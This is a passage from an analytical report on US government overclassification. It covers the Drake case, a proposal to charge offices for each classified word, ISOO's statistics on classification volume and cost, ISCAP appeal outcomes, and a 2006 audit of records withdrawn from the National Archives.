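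The felony case collapsed just before trial. The Department of Justice offered Drake a plea agreement on June 9, 2011, and he pleaded guilty the next day to a misdemeanor, intentionally exceeding his authorized access to a computer (Department of Justice, *Former NSA Senior Executive Pleads Guilty to Unauthorized Access of Government Computer*, 2011). He admitted that between about February 2006 and March 2007 he took official information from the NSA's internal network and gave it to someone who was not allowed to have it, as quoted in emptywheel's *Thomas Drake Signs Plea Agreement; Government Attempt to Expand Espionage Act Fails* (2011). The government did not prove that he had violated the Espionage Act.

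Judge Richard Bennett sentenced Drake on July 15, 2011. Max (2011), an activist blogger who linked to the Baltimore Sun's report, wrote that the sentence was probation with no fine. FAS's *Handling of Drake Leak Case was “Unconscionable,” Court Said* (2011) reports that Bennett compared the government's treatment of Drake to British tyranny before the Revolution. Ifrah Law's *Judge Delivers Rebuke to Prosecutors in Sentencing NSA Official* explains that he was angry that the government took four years after searching Drake's home to drop the charges. His criticism was not a ruling on the email's marking.

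That same month, J. William Leonard filed a complaint about the email with ISOO, which he had once directed. He wanted the officials responsible punished for breaking Obama's order. He said the email contained no technical details and nothing specific about the NSA's effort, and that it mentioned programs only by unclassified nicknames, without revealing what they did. He agreed that details of an attack on a government computer could be secret, but found none in the email. If it had contained any, he argued, the NSA should not have declassified it.

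Leonard was not a neutral observer, since he had served as an unpaid expert for Drake's defense and had advised Goitein and Shapiro throughout their study. But he had also overseen classification across the executive branch for five years, and he considered the system an essential tool of national security.

ISOO took almost a year and a half to reply. On December 26, 2012, its director, John Fitzpatrick, wrote that he had found no violation in the original marking or in the decision to keep it. He said the email's contents met the standards for classification and that, although people could criticize the marking, it did not "rise to the level of willful acts in violation of the Order" (quoted in Aftergood, 2013, *Classification Complaint Arising from Thomas Drake Case Dismissed*).

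Fitzpatrick also told Aftergood that ISOO had no authority over decisions to prosecute. He thought Leonard had read the case too narrowly by treating one email as its main basis, since agencies choose evidence partly to avoid exposing secrets in court. This is reasonable, because if prosecutors pick the least sensitive documents they can use, outsiders can infer little about the rest of the evidence from a dull email in the court file. But his point doesn't explain why the email needed to be classified Secret.

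Leonard (2012) replied five days later. He objected mainly to the conduct of senior officials at the NSA and the Justice Department, who he said had examined the email, made false claims about its contents and stood by the marking even after the NSA had declassified it. He was not much troubled by the original marking, which he thought improper but "reflexive rather than willful". He suggested consulting an independent body such as ISCAP when a prosecution depends on whether something is properly classified. He also wrote that, after this decision, still no official had ever been held accountable for abusing the classification system.

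Fitzpatrick did not dispute that record when Aftergood asked him about it. He blamed a culture that prioritizes protecting information and preventing accidental disclosure, and said overclassification "is less generally policed against".

The sanctions clause also covers negligence, but the exchange left that part untested. Leonard had accused officials of acting willfully, and in the passages Aftergood quoted from his reply, Fitzpatrick assessed the case by that standard. If Leonard was right that someone marked the email improperly out of habit, that could have been negligent. If complaints succeed only when they prove a deliberate violation, an official who marks by habit has little to fear.

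The case is stronger evidence about how classification rules are enforced than about whether the email was properly classified, because a former oversight director and a serving one read the same two pages and disagreed about whether they could be Secret. The suspected misuse of the marking led only to correspondence, while Drake's suspected offense led to a search of his home and ten felony charges, which ended in a misdemeanor.

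### Charging for secrets

Lin thought that Goitein and Shapiro had missed a major incentive, which is that classifying something costs officials and their agencies nothing. In economic terms, classification is a free good, and people tend to overuse free goods unless something else stops them. Protecting secrets does cost the government money, but an official who marks one more paragraph as classified sees no change in the office's budget.

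Lin proposed putting a price on each classified word. The cost of a document would be

*C* = Σ *C*ᵢ*W*ᵢ

where *W*ᵢ is the number of words in paragraphs at a given level of classification and *C*ᵢ is the price per word at that level. Unclassified words would cost nothing. In Lin's example, a document has 4,000 unclassified words, 450 Secret words and 200 Top Secret words. If a Secret word costs 5 points and a Top Secret word costs 50, the document scores 2,250 plus 10,000, or 12,250 points.

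He then converted the points into dollars. For fiscal year 2013, he divided the estimated $11.6 billion cost of the classification system by about 80.2 million classification decisions, getting roughly $145 per decision. Assuming that each decision covered a paragraph of about 40 words, mostly at the Secret level, he calculated a price of $3.60 per Secret word. He set the price of a Top Secret word at ten times that, $36, and a Confidential word at about $1. At those prices, the sample document would cost $8,820.

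Each office would receive an annual budget that it could spend that year only on producing classified documents. If it spent less, it could keep some or all of the difference for other work the following year. If it spent more, it would have to take money from other parts of its budget or ask for extra funds. Software would show authors the cost of each document as they wrote, along with the office's total for the year.

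Lin also proposed letting an office earn the right to classify a new document by declassifying older ones with, for example, ten times its score. A record would earn less credit the closer it was to its declassification date, to stop offices from meeting the target with records about to be released anyway.

The prices are imprecise. Lin's $145 is an average, and protecting one more email on an already secure computer system may add almost no cost. Lin acknowledged that an agency might have to set the price more or less arbitrarily, and that officials could see it as a fee or a fine. The price also reflects only the cost of protection and does not rise when the public or another agency badly needs the information, so the official still has no direct reason to consider *V*.

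Officials would certainly try to game the system, and Lin's plan relied on it. He expected them to mention secrets less often and gather them into fewer paragraphs, which would make the documents easier to share and later to declassify. Merging ten classified paragraphs into one would not save money, because officials would pay by the word. A reviewer of Lin's draft worried that analysts would leave out important details to save money. Lin replied that busy readers often prefer short memos, and that under his basic scheme, urgent operational documents would cost nothing if the agency declassified them within weeks or months.

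Underclassification is a more serious danger. Classifying a paragraph costs the same whether its release would embarrass someone or get a pilot killed. If the radar finding is 40 words long, marking it Secret would cost the program head's office $144. If he cared about that money as much as his own, he would leave the finding unmarked whenever he would rather face the expected effort and blame than lose $144, even if the enemy could use the finding.

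Several things limit this danger. The office could move money from elsewhere or declassify old records to pay for a necessary secret, and the penalties for disclosing sensitive information would remain. Marking an informant's two-word name would also cost just $72 at the Top Secret rate, if the name stood in its own paragraph. The risk is greater for long technical documents, where the harm from a missing marking may appear years later and nobody may connect it to the person who left it off.

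Lin accepted that software could not tell a legitimate secret from a needless one, so agencies would still need audits and good classification guides. He argued that audits affect only the documents someone checks, while a price affects every document. He also rejected a simple cap on the amount of classified information because managers could raise it whenever they liked. But Congress or agency leaders could weaken his scheme the same way, by giving offices larger classification budgets.

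He recommended trying the system in a few offices first, perhaps with scores instead of money. Even measuring how much classified information each office produced would be useful. His argument that classification is overused because it is free rests on economic theory, and such an experiment would begin to test it.

### Other causes of overclassification

Officials might overclassify for reasons that have little to do with rewards and penalties, such as not knowing the rules. Before Obama's order, the executive orders on classification did not require derivative classifiers to be trained in deciding what to mark. ISOO's directive did require some training, but agencies often neglected it. In fiscal year 2008, ISOO found that most original classification authorities at one agency had not been trained in their duties. Officials told Goitein and Shapiro that their training focused on protecting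 secrets and hardly covered the limits of their authority.

Ignorance alone should lead people to omit necessary markings as well as add needless ones. If their mistakes mostly favor secrecy, there must be another cause, such as one-sided training or fear of blame.

Vague classification guides may also cause overclassification. A 2005 State Department guide told staff to classify information about some international disputes if its release might "inflame emotions, or otherwise prejudice U.S. interests". Almost any frank report on a dispute could meet that test, so an employee who follows such a guide may overclassify while trying to obey the rules. But the officials who write the guides face the incentives described above, and a broad instruction is quicker to write and less likely to leave a secret unclassified.

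Software may have made overclassification worse by reducing the effort of marking to a few clicks. On many classified systems, people who write a document or email choose its classification from a menu. The menu may already have a level filled in, and busy people may accept that level. The Coolidge Committee was already complaining about overclassification in 1956, so computers can't have started the problem.

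The evidence for deliberate concealment is vivid because officials sometimes wrote down their motives, as the Atomic Energy Commission official did in 1947. Some insiders think concealment is the main cause of overclassification. Erwin Griswold had asked the Supreme Court in 1971 to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1989 he wrote that classifiers were mainly worried about government embarrassment. That conflicts with the account of Rodney McDaniel, a former National Security Council official, who attributed as much as 90 percent of classification to protecting bureaucratic turf.

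Well-known cases may also exaggerate the role of concealment, because journalists and historians have more reason to pursue a scandal than a dull report. Many needless secrets hide nothing embarrassing. The Navy kept a report on shark attacks classified until 1958, and in 2006 an American diplomat's description of a typical wedding in Dagestan, a republic in southern Russia, was marked Confidential.

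Finally, some officials may think releasing information is more dangerous than outsiders believe. They may be right, since they know about threats that outsiders don't. This differs from fearing blame, because an official worried about informants would keep withholding their files even with a written promise that nobody would be punished for a mistake. Lin suspected that many people in national security accept that overclassification is widespread but think it seldom happens in their own office, because the subjects they handle really are important.

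Goitein and Shapiro relied mainly on testimony, earlier inquiries and inspections, and Lin on economic theory. Their evidence makes a strong case that the incentives exist, but it can't show how much overclassification each one causes. An experiment could help. An agency could give several hundred cleared employees the same invented documents, after a panel had agreed on which ones needed protection. It could then change one condition at a time for randomly chosen groups:

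- If a short course on the rules reduced needless markings, ignorance would be part of the cause.
- If a more precise guide reduced them, vague instructions would be partly to blame.
- If people marked less when the menu started at Unclassified, the software would matter.
- If a promise of immunity for honest mistakes reduced needless markings, fear of blame would be driving some of them.
- If employees marked a report of a blunder more often when their own agency had made it, that would suggest concealment.

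Needless markings that persisted despite all these changes might come from honest caution, or the panel might have underestimated the danger. The agency would also need to check that the number of real secrets left unmarked had not risen. Employees who knew they were in an experiment might take more care than usual, so the agency would need to compare the results with markings on real documents.

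Goitein and Shapiro recommended testing their reforms in one or two agencies for two to three years. The agencies would introduce the forms, audits, training, penalties and awards together. If overclassification fell, they would have good reason to keep the reforms, but they would not know which had worked.

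## What the oversight office's counts and costs show

Officials' accounts explain why they might classify too much, but not how much they classify. The only figures for the whole government come from ISOO, whose annual reports go back to 1979. Until fiscal year 2017, ISOO published the number of officials with original classification authority, the number of original and derivative decisions, and an estimate of what the system cost. If officials lose nothing by marking a document classified, these totals should be large and hard to reduce. They are large, but some fell sharply, and it is often difficult to tell whether officials were classifying less or agencies were counting differently.

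### Volume from 1998 to 2024

Most of the figures below come from ISOO's *2017 Report to the President*, whose tables go back to 1998. The numbers of officials for 2023 and 2024 come from ISOO (2024) and ISOO's report for fiscal year 2024.

| Fiscal year | Original classification authorities | Original decisions | Derivative decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 3,903 | 137,005 | 7.2 million |
| 2001 | 4,132 | 260,678 | 20.9 million (first reported as 32.8 million) |
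| 2004 | 4,007 | 351,150 (highest since 1998) | 15.3 million |
| 2008 | 4,109 | 203,541 | 23.2 million |
| 2009 | 2,557 | 183,224 | 54.7 million |
| 2011 | 2,362 | 127,072 | 92.1 million |
| 2012 | 2,326 | 73,477 | 95.2 million (highest since 1998) |
| 2014 | 2,276 | 46,800 | 77.5 million |
| 2015 | 2,199 | 53,425 | 52.8 million |
| 2016 | 2,215 | 39,240 | 55.2 million |
| 2017 | 1,867 | 58,501 | 49.4 million |
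| 2023 | 1,678 | not published | not published |
| 2024 | 1,661 | not published | not published |

The fall in classification decisions that the Moynihan Commission had cited as evidence of declining secrecy did not last. According to ISOO's *FY 1997 Report to the President*, officials made 158,788 original decisions that year, about 50 percent more than the year before. The number reached 260,678 in fiscal year 2001, dropped to 217,288 in the year after the September 11 attacks, and then rose to a peak in 2004, when the United States was fighting in Afghanistan and Iraq.

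It then fell by almost 90 percent, to 39,240 in 2016. This was the lowest number ever reported, and the total had never dropped below 100,000 between 1980 and 2011 (FAS 2017). FAS welcomed the news but warned that the reduction "cannot bear too much interpretive weight". In 2017 the number rose by 49 percent.

Derivative decisions rose while original decisions were falling, reached 95.2 million in 2012, and then fell by nearly half in five years.

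### How agencies counted

Original decisions are fairly easy to count because few people can make them. Derivative decisions are much harder to count, since almost anyone with a clearance can make them, often several times a day, so agencies estimated their number from samples. ISOO considered the figures for original decisions more exact.

Suppose an agency asks 100 of its 10,000 cleared employees to track their classified documents for two weeks, and they report 500. Scaling up to the whole staff and a full year gives 1.3 million derivative classification decisions. The next year, the agency tells the sample to include emails, and the same people doing the same work report 2,000 items, which raises the estimate to 5.2 million. The government's total goes up by 3.9 million even though nobody has become more secretive.

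Changes like this probably explain some of the largest swings in the table. The estimate nearly tripled from 7.9 million in 1999 to 22.7 million in 2000. ISOO's *2000 Report to the President* (2001) states that the change from paper to electronic records was making the old sampling systems obsolete. In 2009 the total more than doubled, and the number of Top Secret derivative decisions rose from 3.5 million to 19.1 million. Agencies had begun to count emails and other electronic records that their earlier estimates had missed. This probably accounts for most of the jump, since officials are unlikely to have produced over five times as many Top Secret documents as the year before.

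The same doubt applies to decreases. The total fell by almost a third between 2014 and 2015, but one or two large agencies could have caused this by changing how they count.

ISOO has published conflicting figures for fiscal year 2001. Its *Report to the President* for that year put derivative decisions at 32.8 million, an increase of 44 percent over 2000. The table that ISOO published in 2018 gives 20.9 million for 2001, a decrease of 8 percent.

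ISOO also misread its own tables. It wrote that original decisions increased and derivative decisions decreased in 2017 "for the first time in four years". But original decisions had also increased in 2015, and derivative decisions had decreased in 2013, 2014 and 2015.

The estimates still had some value. In ISOO's *Report to the President* for fiscal year 2016, its director, Mark Bradley, conceded that the derivative figures were problematic but said they helped show where agencies were creating classified documents, and so where ISOO should direct its oversight. A year later ISOO added that many agencies had used much the same method over time. If an agency always misses half of its emails, its totals will be too low, but a change in those totals may still be real. The figures from 2012 to 2017 are therefore some evidence of a decline, particularly since Top Secret, Secret and Confidential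 markings all fell over the period.

Even the more exact figures can mislead if a few officials make a large share of the decisions. The whole increase in original decisions in 2017 was at the Secret level, which went from 27,113 to 48,056, while decisions at the other two levels fell. ISOO suggested that officials might be choosing Secret so that more people could read the information, but said it was too early to know. The share of original decisions with a limit of ten years or less was 70 percent in 2011, 30 percent in 2016 and 66 percent in 2017. ISOO thought officials were probably choosing shorter periods to save money. A single large program that classified thousands of items at once, at the same level and for the same period, could have produced the same results.

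### Fewer officials, but not fewer secrets

The number of original classification authorities is the most reliable figure in the table, because agencies have to name these officials to appoint them, and it has fallen the most steadily. INFOdocket's *NARA’s Information Security Oversight Office Releases 32nd Annual Report to the President* (2012) reprints ISOO's list of positive developments, which begins with the record low of 2,362 authorities in fiscal year 2011. That number was down from 4,109 in 2008, but derivative decisions had roughly quadrupled over the same period, to 92.1 million.

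The two figures can move in opposite directions because one original decision can lead to any number of derivative ones. In the earlier example, the head of the radar program makes one original decision about the radar's weakness in rain and enters it in the guide. If 200 people working on the radar each mention the weakness in 30 documents a year, they make 6,000 derivative decisions a year and no original ones. If the Navy then takes away the program head's authority, the number of original classification authorities falls by one, but the entry stays in the guide and the 200 people keep marking their documents Secret.

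Many of these officials also never use their authority. At one agency that ISOO inspected in fiscal year 2024, several of them had not classified or declassified anything for over a decade. At another, none of the four officials with the authority had made a decision in nearly 15 years. ISOO concluded that many of the people who held the authority didn't need it. Since these people don't use it, taking it away from them wouldn't reduce the number of documents that become secret.

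Officials who keep original classification authority can also classify more. In 2017 the number of officials with this authority fell by 16 percent, while original classification decisions rose by 49 percent.

A fall in original decisions can be just as misleading. An official might classify fifty test reports on the radar one at a time, which counts as fifty decisions, or write one line in the guide making all the radar's test results Secret, which counts as one. The second method hides at least as much information and possibly more, since it also covers reports that nobody has written yet. The number of guides has the same weakness, because merging guides lowers the count without in itself releasing anything. Agencies cancelled 221 guides and consolidated 533 in a review that ended in June 2017. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery, merged all of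 its guides into one. ISOO praised the result, partly because the new guide explained why each item needed protection and how to discuss it in unclassified terms, which should help people mark documents more accurately.

Reducing the number of original classification authorities may still be worthwhile, because a smaller group is easier to train and fewer people can then create new kinds of secrets. But other people do most of the marking. The Moynihan Commission found that original decisions made up six percent of all classification decisions in 1995. By 2017 the share was about 0.1 percent, or roughly one in 850. Part of this change must come from counting emails. Even so, the executive order places its strictest demands on the people who make original decisions and requires only that those making the rest copy markings correctly.

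### What the government spends

ISOO estimated that classification cost the government $2.7 billion in fiscal year 1995 and $18.39 billion in fiscal year 2017, the last year for which it published a total.

| Fiscal year | Estimated cost to the government | Includes the intelligence agencies? |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | $2.7 billion | No |
| 2008 | $8.64 billion | No |
| 2009 | $8.81 billion | No |
| 2010 | $10.17 billion | No |
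| 2013 | $11.63 billion | Yes |
| 2014 | $14.98 billion | Yes |
| 2015 | $16.17 billion | Yes |
| 2016 | $16.89 billion | Yes |
| 2017 | $18.39 billion | Yes |

ISOO only began including the intelligence agencies' costs in 2013, so the almost sevenfold rise in its totals partly reflects their addition. It is fairer to compare years on the same side of that change. Costs more than tripled between 1995 and 2008, while consumer prices rose by about 40 percent, and they rose by 58 percent between 2013 and 2017. The totals exclude the costs of private companies that do classified work for the government, which ISOO estimated separately at $1.21 billion in 2008 and $1.49 billion in 2017.

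Very little of this money pays for deciding what should be secret. The largest item in 2017 was $6.59 billion for protecting classified computer systems. Agencies also spent $5.45 billion on security management, oversight and planning, $2.63 billion on physical security, and $836 million on education and training. Personnel security, which includes investigating people for clearances, cost $2.14 billion.

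Agencies spent $102.58 million on declassification, or about $1 for every $178 they spent on everything else. Declassification spending fell by five percent that year while the total rose by nine percent, and ISOO reported that declassification's share of the total was shrinking every year. ISOO warned that this would cost more in the long run, because agencies must keep guarding whatever they do not release.

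This is what one would expect if officials gain little from releasing records. But the system could be working well even if the two sums are far apart. Most of the money protects current information, much of which may need protection, and building a secure network for pilots and spies is bound to cost more than paying people to read old files.

Between 2013 and 2017, spending rose by $6.8 billion even though, by ISOO's count, derivative decisions fell by 38 percent and original decisions hardly changed. Lin divided the cost by the number of decisions to get his price of about $145 per decision for 2013, and the same calculation gives about $372 for 2017. Under his scheme, the price of a Secret word would have risen from $3.60 to more than $9, even though protecting any particular word had probably not become two and a half times as expensive. Most of the $1.5 billion increase in 2017 came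 from one category, security management, oversight and planning, which grew by 28 percent. Agencies may have hired more security managers, or they may have moved existing costs into that category.

Agencies also had trouble deciding which costs to include. A guard at the gate of a naval laboratory protects its staff and unclassified computers as well as its secrets. The laboratory would probably employ a guard even if it had no secrets, so someone has to decide how much of the guard's salary to report as a classification cost. Agencies told ISOO that they found such overlapping costs difficult to measure. ISOO could not audit the agencies' figures or reconstruct how they had arrived at them, and it said this undermined the whole process.

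According to ISOO, part of the problem was that agencies didn't request money for classification as a separate budget item, so they had no such item to look up when ISOO asked what they had spent. Lin had argued that classification costs nothing to the official who does it, and in ISOO's account the agency's leaders don't clearly see what it costs either.

No estimate of this kind includes the harm that secrecy does to people who needed the information. If an engineer who never saw the radar finding spends two years designing a system that depends on the radar, the waste will appear in the engineer's program budget, not as a cost of classification. The estimates also leave out the harm that secrecy prevents. If the marking keeps an enemy from learning how to get a drone past the radar, it may save a ship and its crew, but no agency will report that to ISOO.

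### The cost of clearance investigations

ISOO stopped publishing total costs after fiscal year 2017, but it later began asking agencies what they spent on investigating and reinvestigating people for security clearances. This should be one of the easier costs to report, because each investigation is a distinct task concerning a particular person. These are the totals they gave:

| Fiscal year | Reported cost of clearance investigations |
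|---|---|
| 2021 | $1.5 billion |
| 2022 | $714 million |
| 2023 | about $300 million |
| 2024 | $983 million |

Reported spending fell by more than half two years in a row and then more than tripled. ISOO wrote in April 2024 that spending might really have fallen that fast, but that agencies were more likely counting differently each year because they had no standard method. It said this was "rendering the current agency cost estimating process useless". In the next year's report, ISOO said only that the cause was unclear.

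Some of the decline could be real. For example, agencies had been introducing automated monitoring of people with clearances, so they may have needed fewer full reinvestigations. But that would not explain why the cost shot up again in 2024.

The older totals rose smoothly, by between 4 and 29 percent a year from 2013 to 2017, which makes them look more believable. Errors in different categories may have partly canceled out, or agencies may have produced each year's estimate by adjusting the last one, which would keep the totals steady even if they were wrong. The $18.39 billion figure is best taken as evidence that classification costs the government many billions of dollars a year.

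### Why ISOO stopped publishing totals

Bradley promised in the report for fiscal year 2016 that ISOO would keep publishing its estimate of derivative decisions while it worked on better measures. In the next report, ISOO said the estimates were getting harder to verify because agencies now had both paper and electronic records and the amount of information kept growing. FAS's *Information Security Oversight Office* lists a memo dated September 21, 2018, in which ISOO's director suspended the collection of classification statistics for that fiscal year.

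The report for fiscal year 2018 was much thinner as a result. The National Security Archive, a private group that seeks the release of government records, listed the omissions in *ISOO's FY2018 Classification Report to the President* (2019), a post on its blog, Unredacted. ISOO no longer gave the cost of classification or the numbers of original decisions, formal challenges to markings and pages that agencies had reviewed for release.

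Bradley said in ISOO's *Security Classification Update FY18* that his office had begun to reform how it collected data. He expected this to take several years and to need help from the White House, the agencies, Congress and others. By its report for fiscal year 2024, ISOO had not resumed publishing total costs or the number of decisions. That report (ISOO 2025), released in September 2025, was still the newest annual report on ISOO's blog in June 2026.

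There were good reasons to stop publishing the derivative estimates. They took agencies time to produce, and people could easily mistake them for actual counts. A newspaper might report that the government created 95 million secrets in 2012, when many of those items were probably emails repeating something already secret.

The case for dropping the count of original decisions is much weaker. Only a year earlier, ISOO had described it as one of the few measures that accurately reflected restraint, and ISOO's complaints about sampling and email did not apply to it. The count had also just risen by 49 percent. ISOO had said it did not know whether this was an anomaly or the start of a trend, and the 2018 figure would have helped show which. Without these numbers, people outside the government now can't easily tell whether a reform has led officials to classify less.

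### More work and more email

All of these figures are consistent with officials classifying about the right amount. The government collected more intelligence and fought two wars after 2001, so it had more real secrets to protect. Officials also moved from paper to email, and a conversation that once took place over a secure telephone and left no document may now produce a dozen classified messages. If all twelve repeat one properly classified fact, they count as twelve derivative decisions, even though nobody has overclassified anything.

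This is a good reply, because ISOO's totals don't show how much officials wrote altogether. Suppose an office produces 1,000 documents one year and classifies 300 of them. Ten years later it produces 10,000 and classifies 2,000. The count, which is all ISOO would have reported, has gone up almost sevenfold, but the share of documents classified has dropped from 30 percent to 20 percent.

The same argument applies to the decline after 2012, so it would be inconsistent to attribute the earlier rise to email but the decline to restraint alone. Officials may have been more careful about what they marked, or they may have had less secret work to do as the wars wound down.

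Bad incentives would also lead to a great deal of marking, so the totals fit both explanations. Nobody can work out the waste from the cost, either. The Moynihan Commission heard estimates of needless classification ranging from one percent to 90 percent. Of the $18.39 billion the government spent on classification in 2017, that would be anywhere from $184 million to $16.6 billion. Even this range assumes that removing one percent of the secrets would save one percent of the money. It would probably save much less, since a vault needs a lock and a guard whether it holds 900 files or 1,000.

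The totals do show that officials classify on an enormous scale and have done so under presidents of both parties. Agencies reported at least 7 million derivative decisions in every year from 1998 to 2017, and at least 49 million in each of those years after 2008. Even if only one percent of the derivative decisions in 2017 were needless, the lowest estimate the commission heard, officials made about 494,000 needless markings that year, or more than 1,300 a day. Many would have been trivial, such as a Secret label on an email about a meeting, but someone would still have had to protect each document.

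## What second reviewers find when they re-examine secrets

Nobody reread the documents to produce ISOO's totals, so the totals can't separate necessary secrets from needless ones. A better test is to give a classified record to someone who did not mark it and ask whether it meets the standard for classification. This second reader can see the text, unlike a historian outside the government, and has no earlier decision to defend, unlike the head of the radar program. Such reviews are the best available evidence of overclassification, though their results still depend on who picked the records and what the reader had to decide.

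### Appeals to ISCAP

ISCAP, the panel that hears final appeals against agency refusals to declassify, has reviewed records since 1996. In fiscal year 2024 it decided 14 appeals covering 33 documents. ISOO reports that the panel released 20 of them in full and 6 in part, and upheld the agency on the other 7. One appeal concerned papers about US involvement in Laos in 1961. The agencies had kept them entirely secret, and the panel released all of them.

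According to ISCAP (2019), the panel had ruled on 3,168 documents by 2019. It released about 32 percent in full and 43 percent in part, and upheld the agency on 25 percent. Results for a single year are less informative because the sample is small and one appeal can contain dozens of documents. The panel upheld agencies on 23 percent of documents in fiscal year 2018, 47 percent in 2019 and 21 percent in 2024.

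Even over long periods, how often the panel upholds agencies has changed. At first it mostly ruled against them, releasing all or part of 81 of the first 96 documents, according to the National Archives' *Federal Panel Orders Declassification of Selected Cold War Era Documents* (1998). FAS's *ISCAP to Provide Increased Disclosure of Its Decisions* quotes a later tally, in which the panel had upheld agencies on 36 percent of the first 1,195 documents. Subtracting that tally from the 2019 one shows that the panel upheld agencies on only 19 percent of the next 1,973.

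A document counts as released "in part" even if the panel released only one sentence of it. The six documents partly released in 2024 made up 258 of the 436 pages the panel reviewed, and ISOO's report does not give the amount of text released.

The reversals still matter because the panel's members come from the departments that do much of the classifying and have no obvious reason to side with historians. Unredacted's *Is ISCAP a Victim of Its Success* (2017) credits the panel's majority voting, which stops one agency from blocking a release that the others support. In most appeals against a refusal, the agency has also had two chances to release the record, first when someone asked for it and again on internal appeal.

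### Which refusals reach the panel

People tend to appeal the refusals they think are weakest, so the fact that three-quarters of appeals succeed doesn't mean that three-quarters of all secrets are unnecessary. In a hypothetical example, an agency refuses to release 1,000 documents and is wrong about 50 of them. Requesters appeal 40 of the 50 wrong refusals and 13 of the 950 correct ones. If the panel judges every appeal correctly, it overrules the agency on 40 of 53 documents, or about 75 percent, even though the agency was wrong about only 5 percent of the 1,000.

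Requesters choose what to request without reading the text, but they know the subject, the date and what the government has already released. Many are experienced. LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024) found that a small group of researchers dominates the appeals, which narrows the range of subjects the panel sees.

The selection may be weaker than the example suggests. ISOO reported in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort”* that more than half of the pending appeals exist because an agency missed a deadline to respond. Many had never received even an initial decision, so those requesters can't have appealed because a refusal looked weak. They did still choose which record to request, and cared enough to keep going.

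Delay also affects the results. On August 31, 2026, the panel released 38 documents, dated 1950 to 1975, from the files of Louis Nichols, an assistant director of the FBI under Hoover. ISOO lists the case as appeal 2008-026, so it had apparently waited 18 years. The release doesn't prove that withholding the documents in 2008 was a mistake.

The interagency panel that hears classification appeals often overrules agencies, but it also keeps some very old documents secret. ISOO's *Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP)* page reports that in 2026 the panel upheld the classification of three documents in their entirety. One was a telegram from 1963, which it kept secret under the exemption for human intelligence. The panel also backed the CIA in two cases where the agency had refused to confirm or deny that it had any records.

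### A fifty-year queue

About 1,200 appeals were waiting at the end of fiscal year 2024. During the year the panel received 34 new ones, decided 14, and closed another 44 without a ruling, because they did not meet its requirements or the requester had withdrawn. The queue therefore shrank by

14 + 44 − 34 = 24

appeals, and at that rate it would take 1,200 ÷ 24 = 50 years to clear. Someone at the back would wait less than that, because later arrivals would line up behind them. If the panel took cases in order and kept removing 58 a year, that person would wait about 21 years.

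Without the 44 closures, the queue would have grown by 20. It had already grown from 221 appeals in fiscal year 2010 to 1,286 in 2019, while the number of pages the panel decided each year fell from 1,998 to 465. New appeals also fell, from 106 in fiscal year 2018 to 34 in 2024. Some requesters have probably concluded that an appeal isn't worth the wait, though requesters may also have had less to complain about. Agencies reported the equivalent of 23 full-time employees working on declassification for ISCAP in 2024, compared with 539 on Freedom of Information requests.

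A reversal is one of the few things that could make needless withholding uncomfortable for the official responsible. But it comes only if someone appeals and the panel reaches the case, and the official may have retired by then.

A ruling may also change little beyond the document it covers. LLRX reports that agencies do not adopt the panel's decisions as guidance and that the panel publishes no real explanation of its reasoning, so requesters must fight repeatedly over the same kind of information. Under ISOO's new procedures of August 2026, panel staff are to look for cases where one ruling could settle several appeals, and agencies must confirm that they have added the rulings to their classification guides. The panel can also vote to send cases back to agencies that never decided them. That would shorten the panel's queue, but the requester would again depend on the agency that missed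 the first deadline.

### Records that vanished from the open shelves

In December 2005 the researcher Matthew Aid complained to the National Archives that historical records had been withdrawn from public access. His complaint led to the most detailed published review of classification decisions, ISOO's *Audit of the Withdrawal of Records from Public Access* (2006). The auditors found ten separate efforts by agencies and the Archives' own staff to re-examine records that were already public. These efforts had removed at least 25,315 records.

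The agencies argued that many of these records should never have been public, because reviewers had released other agencies' secrets without permission. ISOO's auditors read 1,353 of the withdrawn records to check this. They judged that 64 percent contained information that clearly met the standard for continued classification, 24 percent clearly should not have been withdrawn, and 12 percent were questionable.

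These are shares of the sample, and the auditors sampled some efforts much more heavily than others. The table covers the five efforts from which they took samples.

| Who withdrew the records | Withdrawn | Sampled | Properly withdrawn | Questionable | Wrongly withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 17,702 | 403 | 74% | 18% | 8% |
| CIA, from State Department intelligence files | 3,147 | 427 | 50% | 18% | 32% |
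| Kennedy Library staff | 816 | 251 | 98% | 2% | 0% |
| CIA, after finding a collection online | 254 | 138 | 78% | 9% | 13% |
| Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) | 134 | 134 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The Air Force accounts for 80 percent of the withdrawals in the table but only 30 percent of the sample. Weighting each effort by the number of records it removed lowers the share wrongly withdrawn from 24 percent to about 12 percent and raises the questionable share to about 17 percent. This correction is rough because the auditors could sample Air Force records only from boxes that the Archives had finished processing. They also lacked the guides of many of the agencies whose secrets the Air Force thought it had found.

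FEMA's result is better evidence about procedure than about secrecy. FEMA had cleared all 134 records for release in 1994, then decided in 2002 that they contained secrets. The rules then prohibited agencies from reclassifying anything they had properly released, so the auditors counted all these withdrawals as wrong, even though some of the records might have met the standard for classification. They make up about two-fifths of the wrongly withdrawn records in the sample.

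The CIA's withdrawals from the State Department files are harder to excuse. When the agency reviewed the first batch it had flagged, it proposed to release 32 percent in full and to keep less than 1 percent entirely secret. It then withheld the whole batch, and added a roughly equal number of unclassified records so that nobody could tell which ones held the sensitive information. This had some logic, since a gap in a public file can show an adversary where to look. The CIA had also considered withholding all 55 boxes. But the public lost access to harmless records because they helped conceal the sensitive ones.

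### How strict the auditors were

The audit probably understates needless secrecy in one way, because it counted a withdrawal as proper if any information in the record deserved protection. Many records passed only because they named a CIA official in the list of people who had received a copy. In the CIA's search after the online discovery, about 45 percent of the records that passed did so only for this reason. Nearly all of those records contained one of two names, and the CIA had already declassified one of those names elsewhere.

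The Kennedy Library's perfect score also looks less impressive beside the agencies' own decisions. In one of its two searches, library staff identified 612 records for other agencies to review. By the time of the audit, the agencies had decided on 269 of them and found that 156, or 58 percent, were unclassified or could be released in full. Yet ISOO's auditors thought that 98 percent of their sample from the library still deserved classification. The auditors had the guidance that library staff used to withdraw records, so they may have been judging whether the staff had followed it. The agencies, which owned the information, were deciding whether to keep protecting it.

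The auditors also found that agencies were more likely to wrongly withdraw a record when the supposed secret belonged to another agency. This fits reviewers' incentives, since a reviewer who flags another agency's information avoids blame for releasing it and leaves that agency to do the work.

### From old records to new ones

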